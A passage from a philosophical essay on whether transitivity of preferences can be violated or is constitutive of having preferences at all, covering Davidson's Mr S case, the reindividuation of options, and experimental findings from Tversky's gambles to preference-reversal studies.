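Critics of constitutive rationality often object that something is a requirement only if people can break it. If only transitive preferences counted as preferences, it would be pointless to tell the woman in the café that she ought to have them. Douglas Lavin discusses this idea in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) as the error constraint, which holds that an agent is subject to a principle only if she could violate it. Lavin is critical of the constraint, and it isn't obviously true, since a being that could never make a mistake in arithmetic would still add correctly. But such a being would have no use for advice about adding, and people who defend coherence as a norm usually want to give advice.

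Decision theory faces the same difficulty. If we attribute preferences so that they always satisfy its axioms, the theory can't find fault with anyone. Davidson's late remark that a single failure of transitivity would make the whole theory false, as it would a theory of length, seems to have this consequence. In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier asks what "preference" and "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality. He hopes it can be one, partly because Humeans, who think reason can't tell us what to want for its own sake, need decision theory to supply much of their account of practical rationality.

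His more usual view, that a person's attitudes need only be largely coherent, avoids this problem. She can break any particular principle on a particular occasion and still be mistaken by the standard of that principle. This meets the error constraint. But while the constitutive claim implies that anyone with preferences is largely coherent, it doesn't explain why she should be coherent on a particular occasion, when she could fail to be and still have preferences. Similarly, a speaker who mispronounced every word wouldn't be speaking English, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with mispronouncing one word.

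Davidson argues that a person who breaks a basic principle departs from her own standards, because she has to conform to it most of the time. *Deception and Division* describes one such lapse as a departure from custom or habit. But a habit isn't yet a norm, and a woman who has tea on most mornings makes no mistake when she orders coffee. Similarly, if her preferences are transitive on most menus, we need a further reason to say that she makes a mistake when they aren't.

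Such a reason is easy to find for beliefs. The self-deceived man's two beliefs about his hair can't both be true, so he is wrong about something, whatever his habits are. Preferences aren't true or false in this way. The tenant can have all three of his preferences, act on whichever one applies, and know what he would do if all three houses were available. To show that he is making a mistake, we would need something like the money pump argument. But that argument starts with someone who has cyclic preferences, so anyone who thinks such preferences are impossible can't use it to defend transitivity as a norm.

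## Can any set of choices be redescribed as coherent?

Thirty years before he wrote about the tenant and the three houses, Davidson had used a very similar case as an example of irrational preferences. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagine a head of department who offers a certain Mr S three posts:

- a: a full professorship with a salary of $5,000
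- b: an associate professorship with a salary of $5,500
- c: an assistant professorship with a salary of $6,000

Mr S prefers a to b because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers b to c for the same reason. But he prefers c to a because $1,000 is enough to make up for the lower rank.

Davidson and colleagues think Mr S's reasons could never justify these preferences. It is rational to choose an option only if one prefers no other option to it, and whichever post Mr S takes, he would rather have another. The head of department can also exploit him, as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. Mr S pays $25 to move from c to b and another $25 to move from b to a, and a third payment would take him back to c, $75 poorer.

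All this assumes that Mr S really has a cyclic preference. Someone who had seen only his three choices could say that he changed his mind, that he was indifferent, that he made a mistake, or that the posts were not quite the same options from one choice to the next. If one of these explanations is always available, no choices could count against transitivity.

### Explaining the cycle away

Mr S makes his choices at different times, so each could come from a ranking that was coherent at that moment. Perhaps he ranked a over b over c at first and moved c to the top before his last choice. But if he now has a coherent ranking with c over a, he can't still prefer both a to b and b to c. When the head repeats those two questions, at least one answer must change. If neither does, this explanation requires that Mr S has changed his mind again.

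The number of these extra changes grows as the questions are repeated. Suppose the head asks the three questions ten times in the same order, and Mr S always gives the same answers. Any three answers in a row then form a cycle, so no ranking can fit more than two in a row. The 30 answers therefore require at least 15 successive rankings, which means at least 14 changes of mind.

Indifference is easier to test. If choosing a post shows only that Mr S considers it at least as good as the other, as the Stanford experimenters assumed, his choices are coherent only if he considers all three equally good, so a single clear preference among them would rule out indifference as an explanation. His payments are evidence of such a preference, since a man who is indifferent between two posts has no reason to pay for an exchange. If he were indifferent, he should also choose the other way about half the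 time.

A subtler problem arises when someone is indifferent at every step of a series. Suppose the head lowers the salary for a post one cent at a time. Mr S may consider each offer as good as the one before it and still clearly prefer the first to the last. Davidson and colleagues reply that, to be rational, he must accept that the offers differ in value somewhere in the series, even if he can't detect the difference directly. This is reasonable advice to Mr S, but an observer who used it to describe him would credit him with a preference that none of his choices between neighbouring offers revealed.

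If Mr S slipped when he chose c over a, he should take the choice back when the head points it out, and he shouldn't keep making the same mistake. If he ranks a over b over c and slips one time in ten, the chance that three rounds of questions in a row produce this cycle is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)³, or about one in 1,900. Statistical tests of transitivity rely on calculations like this. If Mr S can explain why he chose c, that also counts against a slip.

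The remaining explanation is that the full professorship he chose over b was not the same option as the one he gave up for c. Perhaps he thinks it would be vain to take the title when he could have had $1,000 more. If we distinguish "a instead of b" from "a instead of c", he can rank the options without a cycle, with "a instead of b" first, followed by b, c and "a instead of c". Davidson and colleagues handle changes over time in the same way, treating an option today and the same option tomorrow as different alternatives.

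To test this explanation, the head could ask whether Mr S would rather hear that he will have to choose between a and b or between a and c. Mr S knows that he would end up with a in the first case and c in the second. He should hope for the first choice if he wants the title but would feel vain about giving up $1,000 for it, and for the second if he simply prefers c to a.

### The charge of emptiness

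Each of these explanations could be false. The worry is that an interpreter determined to find coherence can always switch to another explanation, or keep the same one and add more changes of mind on the chooser's part.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that the principle of charity makes the axioms "vacuously inviolable". They restrict only what a person is disposed to choose at one time, so we can interpret any violation as a change in her preferences. In Piper's example, Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. We can infer from the last choice that he has changed his mind and now ranks H over G over F. Piper compares this to how we treat someone who contradicts herself. We continue to regard her as rational by attributing to her beliefs that obey the laws of logic. Charity also allows us to attribute a cycle of choices to a momentary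 lapse.

Cyril might try to avoid this problem by ranking everything at once, pressing one of several buttons, including one for the circle F–G–H–F. Piper replies that he could still change his mind while looking along the scale. If so, the woman who reads all her answers on a single sheet could also change her mind between the top of the page and the bottom.

Davidson and colleagues try to avoid the problem by treating preferences as dispositions that last for some time and choices as evidence of them. Mr S's choices are evidence that his preferences are irrational, although we would reconsider if we learned that he had changed his mind. Piper thinks this doesn't help, because a man who changes his mind after every choice has only a series of momentary rankings.

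She is right that three choices can't distinguish a lasting cycle from a series of changes of mind. But Davidson and colleagues said we would reconsider if we learned of a change, and we can check whether Mr S heard something new about the posts, whether he remembers thinking differently an hour ago, and whether he changes his mind this often about other things. If the answer is always no, the only evidence for the 14 changes is the cycle they are supposed to explain.

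In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed the appeal to changing tastes as a "quibble". He argued that experiments on choice are meaningless unless we assume that tastes stay constant during the experiment. Piper replies that this doesn't follow. In her view, the theory might survive if it claimed to explain less, and if it can't, we should reject the theory rather than the objection. Edwards does seem to dismiss the objection too quickly, since an assumption isn't true just because experimenters need it. But they can check this one by repeating the questions.

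Piper also limits her claim to people who judge options by a single criterion, as Cyril might judge three fruits by taste alone. She accepts that the psychologist Amos Tversky showed how to identify intransitive behaviour when people use several criteria, though she adds that without repetition one could still suppose their tastes had changed. Mr S weighs rank against salary, so her argument doesn't show that his cycle can't be discovered.

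### Dividing the options

The philosopher John Broome raised a version of the charge that doesn't involve the passage of time. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly.

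Maurice makes sense to us, and we can easily get rid of the cycle. We count staying at home as two options, according to whether the alternative is Rome or mountaineering. His ranking is then:

1. staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

But we can redescribe any cycle this way. Filipović's example is Herb, who says he wants only a high return from his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen. If we distinguish Fiat when the alternative is Renault from Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, Herb's preferences are as coherent as Maurice's.

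If we divide every option in this way, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices. The axiom restricts a person's choices only when the same option appears in more than one of them. A menu of ten drinks has 45 pairs, and if each drink counts as a different option in each pair, there are 90 options and none appears twice, so the woman in the café cannot make choices that form a cycle.

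Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) directs the charge at Humeans. Extreme Humeans think rationality permits any preferences, while moderate ones think it permits any single preference but not every combination. If people may divide options as they please, moderate Humeans can't find fault with any pattern of choices, so in practice their view is no stricter than the extreme one.

### A utility function for any behaviour

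We can go further and treat an agent's whole life as a single option. Let her policy be a complete account of what she would do in every possible situation. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which she follows the policy throughout, and 0 to every other history. Following her policy guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible, so she maximises expected utility. Anyone who ranks options by expected utility satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so we have found coherent preferences that fit everything she does.

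Mr S could have answered the head's three questions in eight ways. This method gives a utility of 1 to the record of answers he gave and 0 to the other seven. If he had preferred a to c, we would have given the 1 to a different record, and he would have been just as coherent. The head also can't use this method to predict what Mr S will do if he has to choose between b and c again. One utility function gives 1 to the record that continues with b, another gives 1 to the record that continues with c, and both fit all his answers so far.

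The woman who always takes the cup on the left also maximises a utility function of this kind, although she may have no preference among the drinks. A stone does too, because a utility function can assign the highest utility to histories in which the stone does nothing.

Banning preferences about histories would be the wrong response, because people have them. AI Impacts, a research organisation, imagines an airline boasting to a customer that it has money-pumped her. She has paid for a return ticket that takes her back to where she began, but she doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, Mr S might enjoy being a full professor for an afternoon and think it worth $75. An interpreter who attributes this preference to him says something interesting about him, which may be false.

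### What a redescription costs

Each distinction between options makes an interpretation less informative. There are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways of choosing from the 45 pairs on a menu of ten drinks. Only 3,628,800 of them, about one in 9.7 million, fit a ranking of the ten drinks. If the woman's choices fit such a ranking, it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless she ranked the drinks. But all 35 trillion fit some ranking of the 90 divided options, so we learn nothing about her from finding that her choices do.

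Drawing a few extra distinctions between options sacrifices little predictive power. Suppose her choices fit a ranking except that she takes juice over tea, though the ranking puts tea higher. We can treat juice as a separate option when the alternative is tea and still use the ranking for the other 44 pairs. But the ranking no longer predicts that one choice, and if we make enough exceptions like this, we are only listing what she chose.

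A distinction between options can be justified if it helps predict other choices. If Maurice hates being a coward, this should show in choices that have nothing to do with holidays, such as whether he speaks up when his employer is in the wrong. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so in her case the option to divide is Rome.

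Although Maurice and Mauricette make the same choices, the two redescriptions imply that they would behave differently in other situations. Suppose a doctor offers each of them a certificate excusing them from climbing. Maurice can then stay home without feeling like a coward, so he should accept it gladly. Mauricette should refuse it and go skiing.

We can also ask people what they care about. James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it matters to him that staying at home is the alternative. If Maurice said it didn't matter, or that he hadn't noticed his preferences were circular, Dreier would conclude that they really are irrational.

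Dreier's test uses preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice's new ranking contains four options and therefore six pairs, but he could face only three of those pairs as choices. For example, he can't choose between mountaineering and the option "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative would then be mountaineering. Dreier thinks Maurice can still consider this pair in his imagination, and if his ranking is transitive, he must prefer that option to mountaineering. Mamou objects that Mauricette needn't have this preference, although her choices seem just as reasonable. Dreier could answer that we should test her on Rome instead. Mamou thinks this would require people to check far too many imaginary pairs before they could call themselves rational. That is a fair objection to a standard of rationality, but an observer who wants to understand Maurice and Mauricette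 should welcome the extra questions.

Filipović has a different objection, that Herb could pass the test too. Herb might sincerely prefer Fiat, when the alternative is Renault, to Volkswagen. If he does, we can't call him irrational on grounds of transitivity, however silly his preferences seem. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain irrationality purely as inconsistency. It matters less to an observer, because Herb could have failed. If he passes, we learn that he was wrong to say he wants only a high return.

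We can also use a cyclic preference to predict choices that we could only record afterwards with a redescription. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) defends a diner called Fred, who weighs the taste of three meals against their prices, much as Mr S weighs rank against salary. Like Fishburn, Baumann assigns numbers to pairs of options. He calculates them by adding the differences between two meals in taste and price.

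We can do the same for Mr S. Let a step in rank count for 2, a difference of $500 in salary for 1, and a difference of $1,000 for 5. He then prefers a to b by 2 − 1 = 1, b to c by the same amount, and c to a by 5 − 4 = 1. Now suppose the head changes the salaries to $5,000, $5,250 and $5,500. A full professor now earns only $500 less than an assistant professor, so Mr S should prefer a to c by 4 − 1 = 3. If a difference of $250 counts for no more than a difference of $500, he should still prefer a to b and b to c, and the cycle should disappear.

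The ranking that distinguishes "a instead of b" from "a instead of c" doesn't by itself imply anything about the new salaries. An interpreter could add a rule about how much money Mr S can give up before he feels vain, and the rule might make the same predictions. But it would have to refer to the same differences in rank and salary, and the interpreter would still need evidence that Mr S worries about vanity. If Mr S says that vanity never occurred to him, and that he would rather be told he will choose between a and c than between a and b, the cyclic preference explains his choices better.

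### Where the limits come from

None of these limits follows from the axioms. Davidson and colleagues point out that mountains ranked by height and cars ranked by price satisfy their definition of a rational ranking. The definition leaves open what counts as the same option, how long a preference should last and what anybody might want. They add that we can't ask whether Mr S's ranking is rational until we have decided what counts as preferring one thing to another. An economist might look at how long a man will work for each option, while a psychologist might accept his statement that he prefers one coloured card to another.

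Lewis supplied some of what is missing with his principles of humanity. If a basic craving for a saucer of mud is unintelligible, so is a basic desire to give one's answers to a head of department in a certain order. He needed a similar restriction in his account of language. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that an interpreter can give every sentence the right truth conditions while assigning crazy meanings to the words. Lewis therefore weighed an interpretation's fit with the evidence against its eligibility, which is greater the more simply its contents can be defined in terms of natural properties. Susan Hurley likewise argued, in *Natural Reasons* (1989), that consistency requires little of anyone until we limit what people can intelligibly value. Broome's restriction concerns rationality. He would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the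 other.

How far we can rely on transitivity also depends on what a preference is based on. Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, although he cares only about taste. Fred's reasons are easy to follow, but it is hard to see how Kurt could prefer the peach to the banana. Baumann suggests that transitivity is built into the idea of a preference based on one criterion. Davidson's comparison with length is most convincing for such preferences, because "tastes better" seems to work like "longer than". It is less convincing for Mr S, who has two criteria and weighs them differently as the gap in salary grows.

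Transitivity has no empirical content by itself, but it has a great deal when combined with assumptions about what the options are, how long preferences last and how often people make mistakes. If someone's choices form a cycle, something in this combination is wrong, and an observer can always keep transitivity by giving up one of the other assumptions. But the observer then needs some evidence that Mr S changed his mind, or that Mr S worries about seeming vain. Without it, if the observer's interpretation also predicts less than one that attributes cyclic preferences to Mr S, we have good reason to prefer the cyclic interpretation.

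This makes it hard to accept Davidson's claim that nothing should convince us of a cyclic preference. If interpreters may divide options without limit, the claim is true, but only because everything is then coherent, including the stone, so coherence could not distinguish creatures with preferences from things without them. If interpreters may draw only distinctions that a person could care about and that help to predict what she does, coherence becomes a real requirement. But a person can then fail to meet it, and Mr S may do so.

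## What do experiments on people show about coherence?

Mr S answered only three questions, so an observer could always suspect that he had changed his mind. Experimenters have since asked people similar questions dozens of times over, often for real money, and counted how often the answers form a cycle. As in Mr S's case, transitivity predicts nothing without assumptions about how long preferences last, how often people make mistakes and how they see the options, so these experiments can only test coherence jointly with those assumptions. If a prediction fails, either coherence or one of the assumptions could be wrong. A successful prediction doesn't establish that people have a fixed ranking either, because Rubinstein and Segal's procedure of sampling one past experience of each option usually produces choices that look transitive without one. Experimenters can make the other assumptions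 as safe as possible, or replace them with weaker ones and check whether the result still holds.

### Stating the odds

In the 1950s, Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had to find an event that each participant treated as an even chance before they could measure anything else. Later psychologists usually avoided this step by telling participants the odds. If a participant is told that a ticket wins $10 with probability 0.3, and she believes it, then her credence that the ticket will win is 0.3, and experimenters need to infer only her utilities from her choices.

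This means assuming what she believes instead of inferring it. She may suspect a trick, or treat one chance in a hundred as no chance at all. How much a wrong assumption matters depends on the axiom. Independence concerns how a person combines prizes with probabilities, so someone who misjudged the odds in Allais's problem could seem to violate it when she doesn't. Transitivity doesn't involve probabilities, so if she prefers gamble a to b, b to c and c to a, her preferences are cyclic whatever she believes the odds are, as long as those beliefs stay the same from one choice to the next.

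### Tversky's gambles

By the late 1960s several experimenters, including Davidson and Marschak, had looked for cycles in repeated choices and found none that were statistically significant. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought they had tested the wrong options. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he designed options so that one particular way of choosing among them would produce a cycle.

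He called this way of choosing a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares two options on the feature she cares about most, but if they differ only slightly on it, she decides by another feature. An employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and then hire the more experienced. The rule is sensible if small differences in IQ scores are unreliable. But suppose each applicant in a series scores slightly higher than the one before and has less experience. The employer will prefer each applicant to the next, but the small differences in IQ can add up to a large one, and he will then prefer the last applicant to the first.

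Tversky's options were five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Between neighbouring gambles, the black part differed by a twenty-fourth of the disc, which is easy to overlook or dismiss. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when the chances differed more.

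Tversky invited eighteen Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of choosing like this. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair of gambles four times in each session, twenty times in all. He mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

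Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences. One student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but a over e only 3 times. All the departures from transitivity were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random errors should have produced equally many in the opposite direction. His statistical test rejected transitivity for five students.

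The spacing of the gambles mattered too. With 36 new students, Tversky compared the original gambles with a set in which the chances differed by twice as much. Thirteen students passed the screening test for intransitivity on the original set, but only six did on the more widely spaced set, as we would expect if people were ignoring small differences.

In interviews afterwards, one student described the rule almost exactly, saying that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." He understood the gambles, wanted money, and could give a reason for each choice, so his preferences had the coherent background that Davidson required, although he did not see where his reasons led when taken together.

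Tversky found the same pattern when students chose between imaginary college applicants. He first estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each student would ignore, then used that estimate to design the applicants. About 31 per cent of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if the students had transitive preferences but sometimes made mistakes. One student, when shown his intransitive choices, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it.

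### Coherent at every moment

Tversky's definition of preference by majorities leads to a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Let P(ab) be the probability that a person chooses a over b. The condition is that if P(ab) ≥ ½ and P(bc) ≥ ½, then P(ac) ≥ ½. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that people can violate this condition without ever having an intransitive preference.

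In their example, a student offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre (a) over the library (b), the library over the coffee shop (c), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The student begins to doubt that she is rational. In fact she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place nearer her classroom, so her ranking is abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays.

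Two of the three rankings put a above b, two put b above c and two put c above a. The majorities therefore form a cycle, as with Condorcet's voters, although she is coherent every day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. They suppose that each time a person chooses, she has some transitive ranking of the options, but that she may have a different one the next time. This is called a mixture model, because her choices come from a mixture of rankings. It allows any set of rankings in any proportions, but it still limits what she can do. On every occasion when she ranks a over b and b over c, she must also rank a over c. The two rankings a over b and b over c must occur together with a probability of at least P(ab) + P(bc) − 1, since otherwise there wouldn't be room for both. So P(ac) must be at least that large, which we can rewrite as

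P(ab) + P(bc) − P(ac) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. The advisor only just satisfies it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chose a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time each, but a over c only 70 per cent of the time, would violate it, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. His majorities are transitive, so he would pass Tversky's test. Yet no timetable could explain his choices, because anyone who is nearer to a than to b on 90 per cent of days, and nearer to b than to c on 90 per cent, must be nearer to a than to c on at least 80 per cent.

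Tversky's student who chose a over e only 3 times out of 20 also chose a over c 14 times and c over e 12 times, so the sum in the inequality is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. If 0.70 and 0.60 are his true probabilities, he should choose a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, or about 6 times out of 20. But someone with a 30 per cent chance of choosing a each time would choose it 3 times or fewer in about 11 per cent of such experiments, so his result could easily be due to chance.

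Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together for each student. Six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were larger than chance could plausibly explain. Regenwetter and colleagues add that Tversky had picked these eight students out of eighteen because they seemed prone to cycles. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his statistical test. With a corrected distribution, they found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one student.

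Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with eighteen unscreened students. Each student chose twenty times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of answers, only two violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student. To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated choosers with probabilities picked at random from those that the model forbids, and the test detected about 77 per cent of them. But probabilities picked at random often violate the model by a wide margin, and the test may miss more people who violate it only slightly, as Tversky's students did.

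The mixture model is very charitable because it lets a person change her ranking between any two questions without requiring evidence that she did. The advisor's teaching timetable could explain such changes, but nobody has suggested why students looking at the same five discs would keep changing their rankings. The advisor's choices would also fit a constant cyclic preference just as well. Someone who always preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, but chose against that preference one time in three, would also choose each option over the next two thirds of the time. The paper proposing the mixture model acknowledges that a model with intransitive preferences might account for its data too, but favors the mixture model because it assumes less.

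This kind of charity has a limit, however. Suppose that the woman in the café chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each 18 times out of 20. Then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, but no mixture of rankings can give more than 1. Davidson's claim that nothing should convince us of a cyclic preference therefore goes further than the mixture model. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) quotes Davidson as saying that we "must strain" to fit our findings to the theory. Regenwetter and colleagues found that they hardly had to strain with most people. That is evidence for transitivity only because they could have found people who chose as the woman in the café does.

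### Replies on Tversky's behalf

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four later experiments that used his gambles. Using newer methods, they found that weak stochastic transitivity fitted three of his eight students poorly, rather than one, and that the triangle inequalities fitted two poorly.

They also compared the transitive models with one in which a person weighs the difference between two prizes against the difference between two chances, and large differences can count for more or less than their size would suggest. We explained Mr S's choices in much the same way, by assigning numbers to gaps in rank and salary. Choice data were available for 90 people across the five experiments. For 26 of them, the best-supported model was one in which their choices break both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle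 inequality. Seven of those 26 came from groups that the experimenters had screened for signs of intransitivity. The other 19 were among the 77 people in the unscreened groups, or about a quarter. None of the 19 came from the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, and it isn't clear why.

Ranyard and colleagues also used people's answers in one set of choices to predict whose majorities would form intransitive cycles in another. A model with such cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have them, but for only 4 of the other 31. These cycles are therefore not just slips, since a slip in one session doesn't predict a slip in the next. The predictions don't rule out changing rankings, because the advisor's majorities would form the same cycle every term. Only violations of the triangle inequality count against that explanation.

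Another approach is to time people's choices. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used the finding that people decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make most mistakes. If cycles came from mistakes, they should usually include at least one slow choice. Using data from two earlier experiments, they divided each participant's choices into fast and slow. In one experiment, 54 per cent of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only fast choices, and in the other 90 per cent did. With a more exact version of this idea, they concluded that a substantial share of the violations reflect really intransitive preferences, whatever form the mistakes take.

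They say that their result settles the debate, which seems too strong. They no longer have to assume anything about how mistakes are distributed, but they have to assume that quick choices reveal strong preferences. A bored participant who habitually takes the bigger prize also chooses quickly. This is still a joint test, although a great deal of independent evidence supports the new assumption.

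Other experimenters have found hardly any true cycles. *Risky decision making* (2016) tests a case in which people seem likely to misread the options. Consider three gambles:

- A: 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12
- B: 90% chance of $96, 10% of $12
- C: 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12

A is better than B, since it replaces some of the chance of $12 with a chance of $14. B is better than C, since it replaces a chance of $90 with a chance of $96. A must therefore be better than C, yet many students choose C over A, perhaps because C has two large prizes and A only one. If these students judged the two simpler comparisons correctly, choosing A over B and B over C, their choices would form a cycle. The experimenters asked each question more than once and used each participant's inconsistent answers to the same question to estimate how often she made mistakes. After allowing for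 these mistakes, they found that very few participants, if any, had intransitive preferences.

That experiment also raised a problem for the mixture model. Standard versions of the model assume that participants' answers to different questions are statistically independent, but in the experiment they were not. The advisor's choices would also be dependent if she had several meetings on one Monday, because she would use Monday's ranking for all of them. Participants also chose the worse gamble less and less often as the experiment went on, so what the experimenters were measuring did not stay constant.

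Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, studied such changes in 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each person faced the same fifteen menus of lotteries five times, without any feedback. In the last round, 57.5 per cent chose as if from a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Cycles also became less common with repetition in Davidson's experiment with Carlsmith. Repeating a question therefore helps an experimenter separate slips from preferences, but it may also help participants form the preferences that the experimenter then measures.

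Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every switch between two options as a sign of indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou examined this warning and found that indifference explains less than it implied. Even when they allowed for indifference, only about a quarter of the participants made 75 choices that all fitted one ranking, and about half of that quarter were indifferent between at least two lotteries. Participants could also decline to choose from a menu, at a small expected cost, so the experimenters weren't forcing them to express preferences they didn't have. Few used this option, and mostly when the choice was hard.

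Inconsistency may not always be a mistake. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, gave people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and found that neither the difficulty of the task nor mental load explained why they switched their choices. People switched more when the lotteries' most striking features conflicted, such as when one had the better chance of an extreme prize. Some may have been switching on purpose, as a diner who likes two dishes might alternate between them. If so, an analysis that treats every switch as an error would misdescribe their behavior.

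These experiments suggest that transitivity describes people's choices better than Tversky's paper implied, but they don't support Davidson's claim that nothing could count as evidence against it. Most people's choices fit a ranking or a mixture of rankings fairly well. A minority seem to choose intransitively among gambles designed to produce such choices, and estimates of the size of this minority depend on what one assumes about mistakes.

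### Preference reversals

Tversky asked his students the same kind of question every time. Larger and more reliable inconsistencies appear when experimenters ask about the same options in two different ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles like these:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

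The safe bet and the long shot have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose one gamble from each of six pairs. Later they looked at the gambles one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic called this a preference reversal, and they later found it among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

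A reversal looks like a cyclic preference. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. If she values each bet exactly as much as its price, then her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3, and values $3 as much as the safe bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the effect would persist in a careful experiment. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations, including confusion, weak incentives and suspicion of psychologists, and designed an experiment to exclude as many as they could, but the effect persisted. When participants played for real money, they priced the long shot higher in 69 of the 99 cases where they had chosen the safe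 bet, or 70 per cent. The opposite reversal occurred in only 22 of the 174 cases where they had chosen the long shot, or 13 per cent. Among participants not playing for real money, the figures were 56 and 11 per cent, so paying people did not make them more consistent.

A charitable interpreter can't explain these reversals away as random slips. If people slipped equally often in choosing and in pricing, they would make the two kinds of reversal equally often, not 69 times and 22 times. Changes of mind don't explain the pattern either, unless people nearly always change their minds in the same direction between choosing and pricing. Bargaining is also a poor explanation. Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect with buying prices as well, and a general habit of bargaining would raise the price of both gambles.

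A better explanation is that the prices are poor evidence of what people prefer. Tversky, Slovic and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also asking people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. For the woman above, the sum might be $4, which lies between her two prices. If she takes the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet, her choices alone form a cycle, because she also took the safe bet over the long shot. But if she takes $4 over the long shot that she has just priced at $5, her choices are transitive and her price was too high.

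Only about 10 per cent of the reversals were cycles of choice. In about 66 per cent, people had overpriced the long shot. The proposed explanation is that when people have to answer in dollars, they give too much weight to the number of dollars they could win.

Charity can therefore preserve transitivity in most of these cases, and the experimenters have found independent evidence for doing so. But it can't make the woman coherent. She says that she wouldn't part with the long shot for less than $5, and then she takes $4 instead of it. An interpreter could remove this conflict by treating the long shot as one option when she prices it and another when she chooses, but she has no reason to care about that difference and would probably be embarrassed to learn that it had affected her answers. It is simpler to say that she made a mistake about what the gamble was worth to her, and we understand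 the mistake well enough to predict it in other people. This explanation also meets Thagard and Nisbett's condition that we call people irrational only if we can show what they are doing instead.

### Measuring degrees of incoherence

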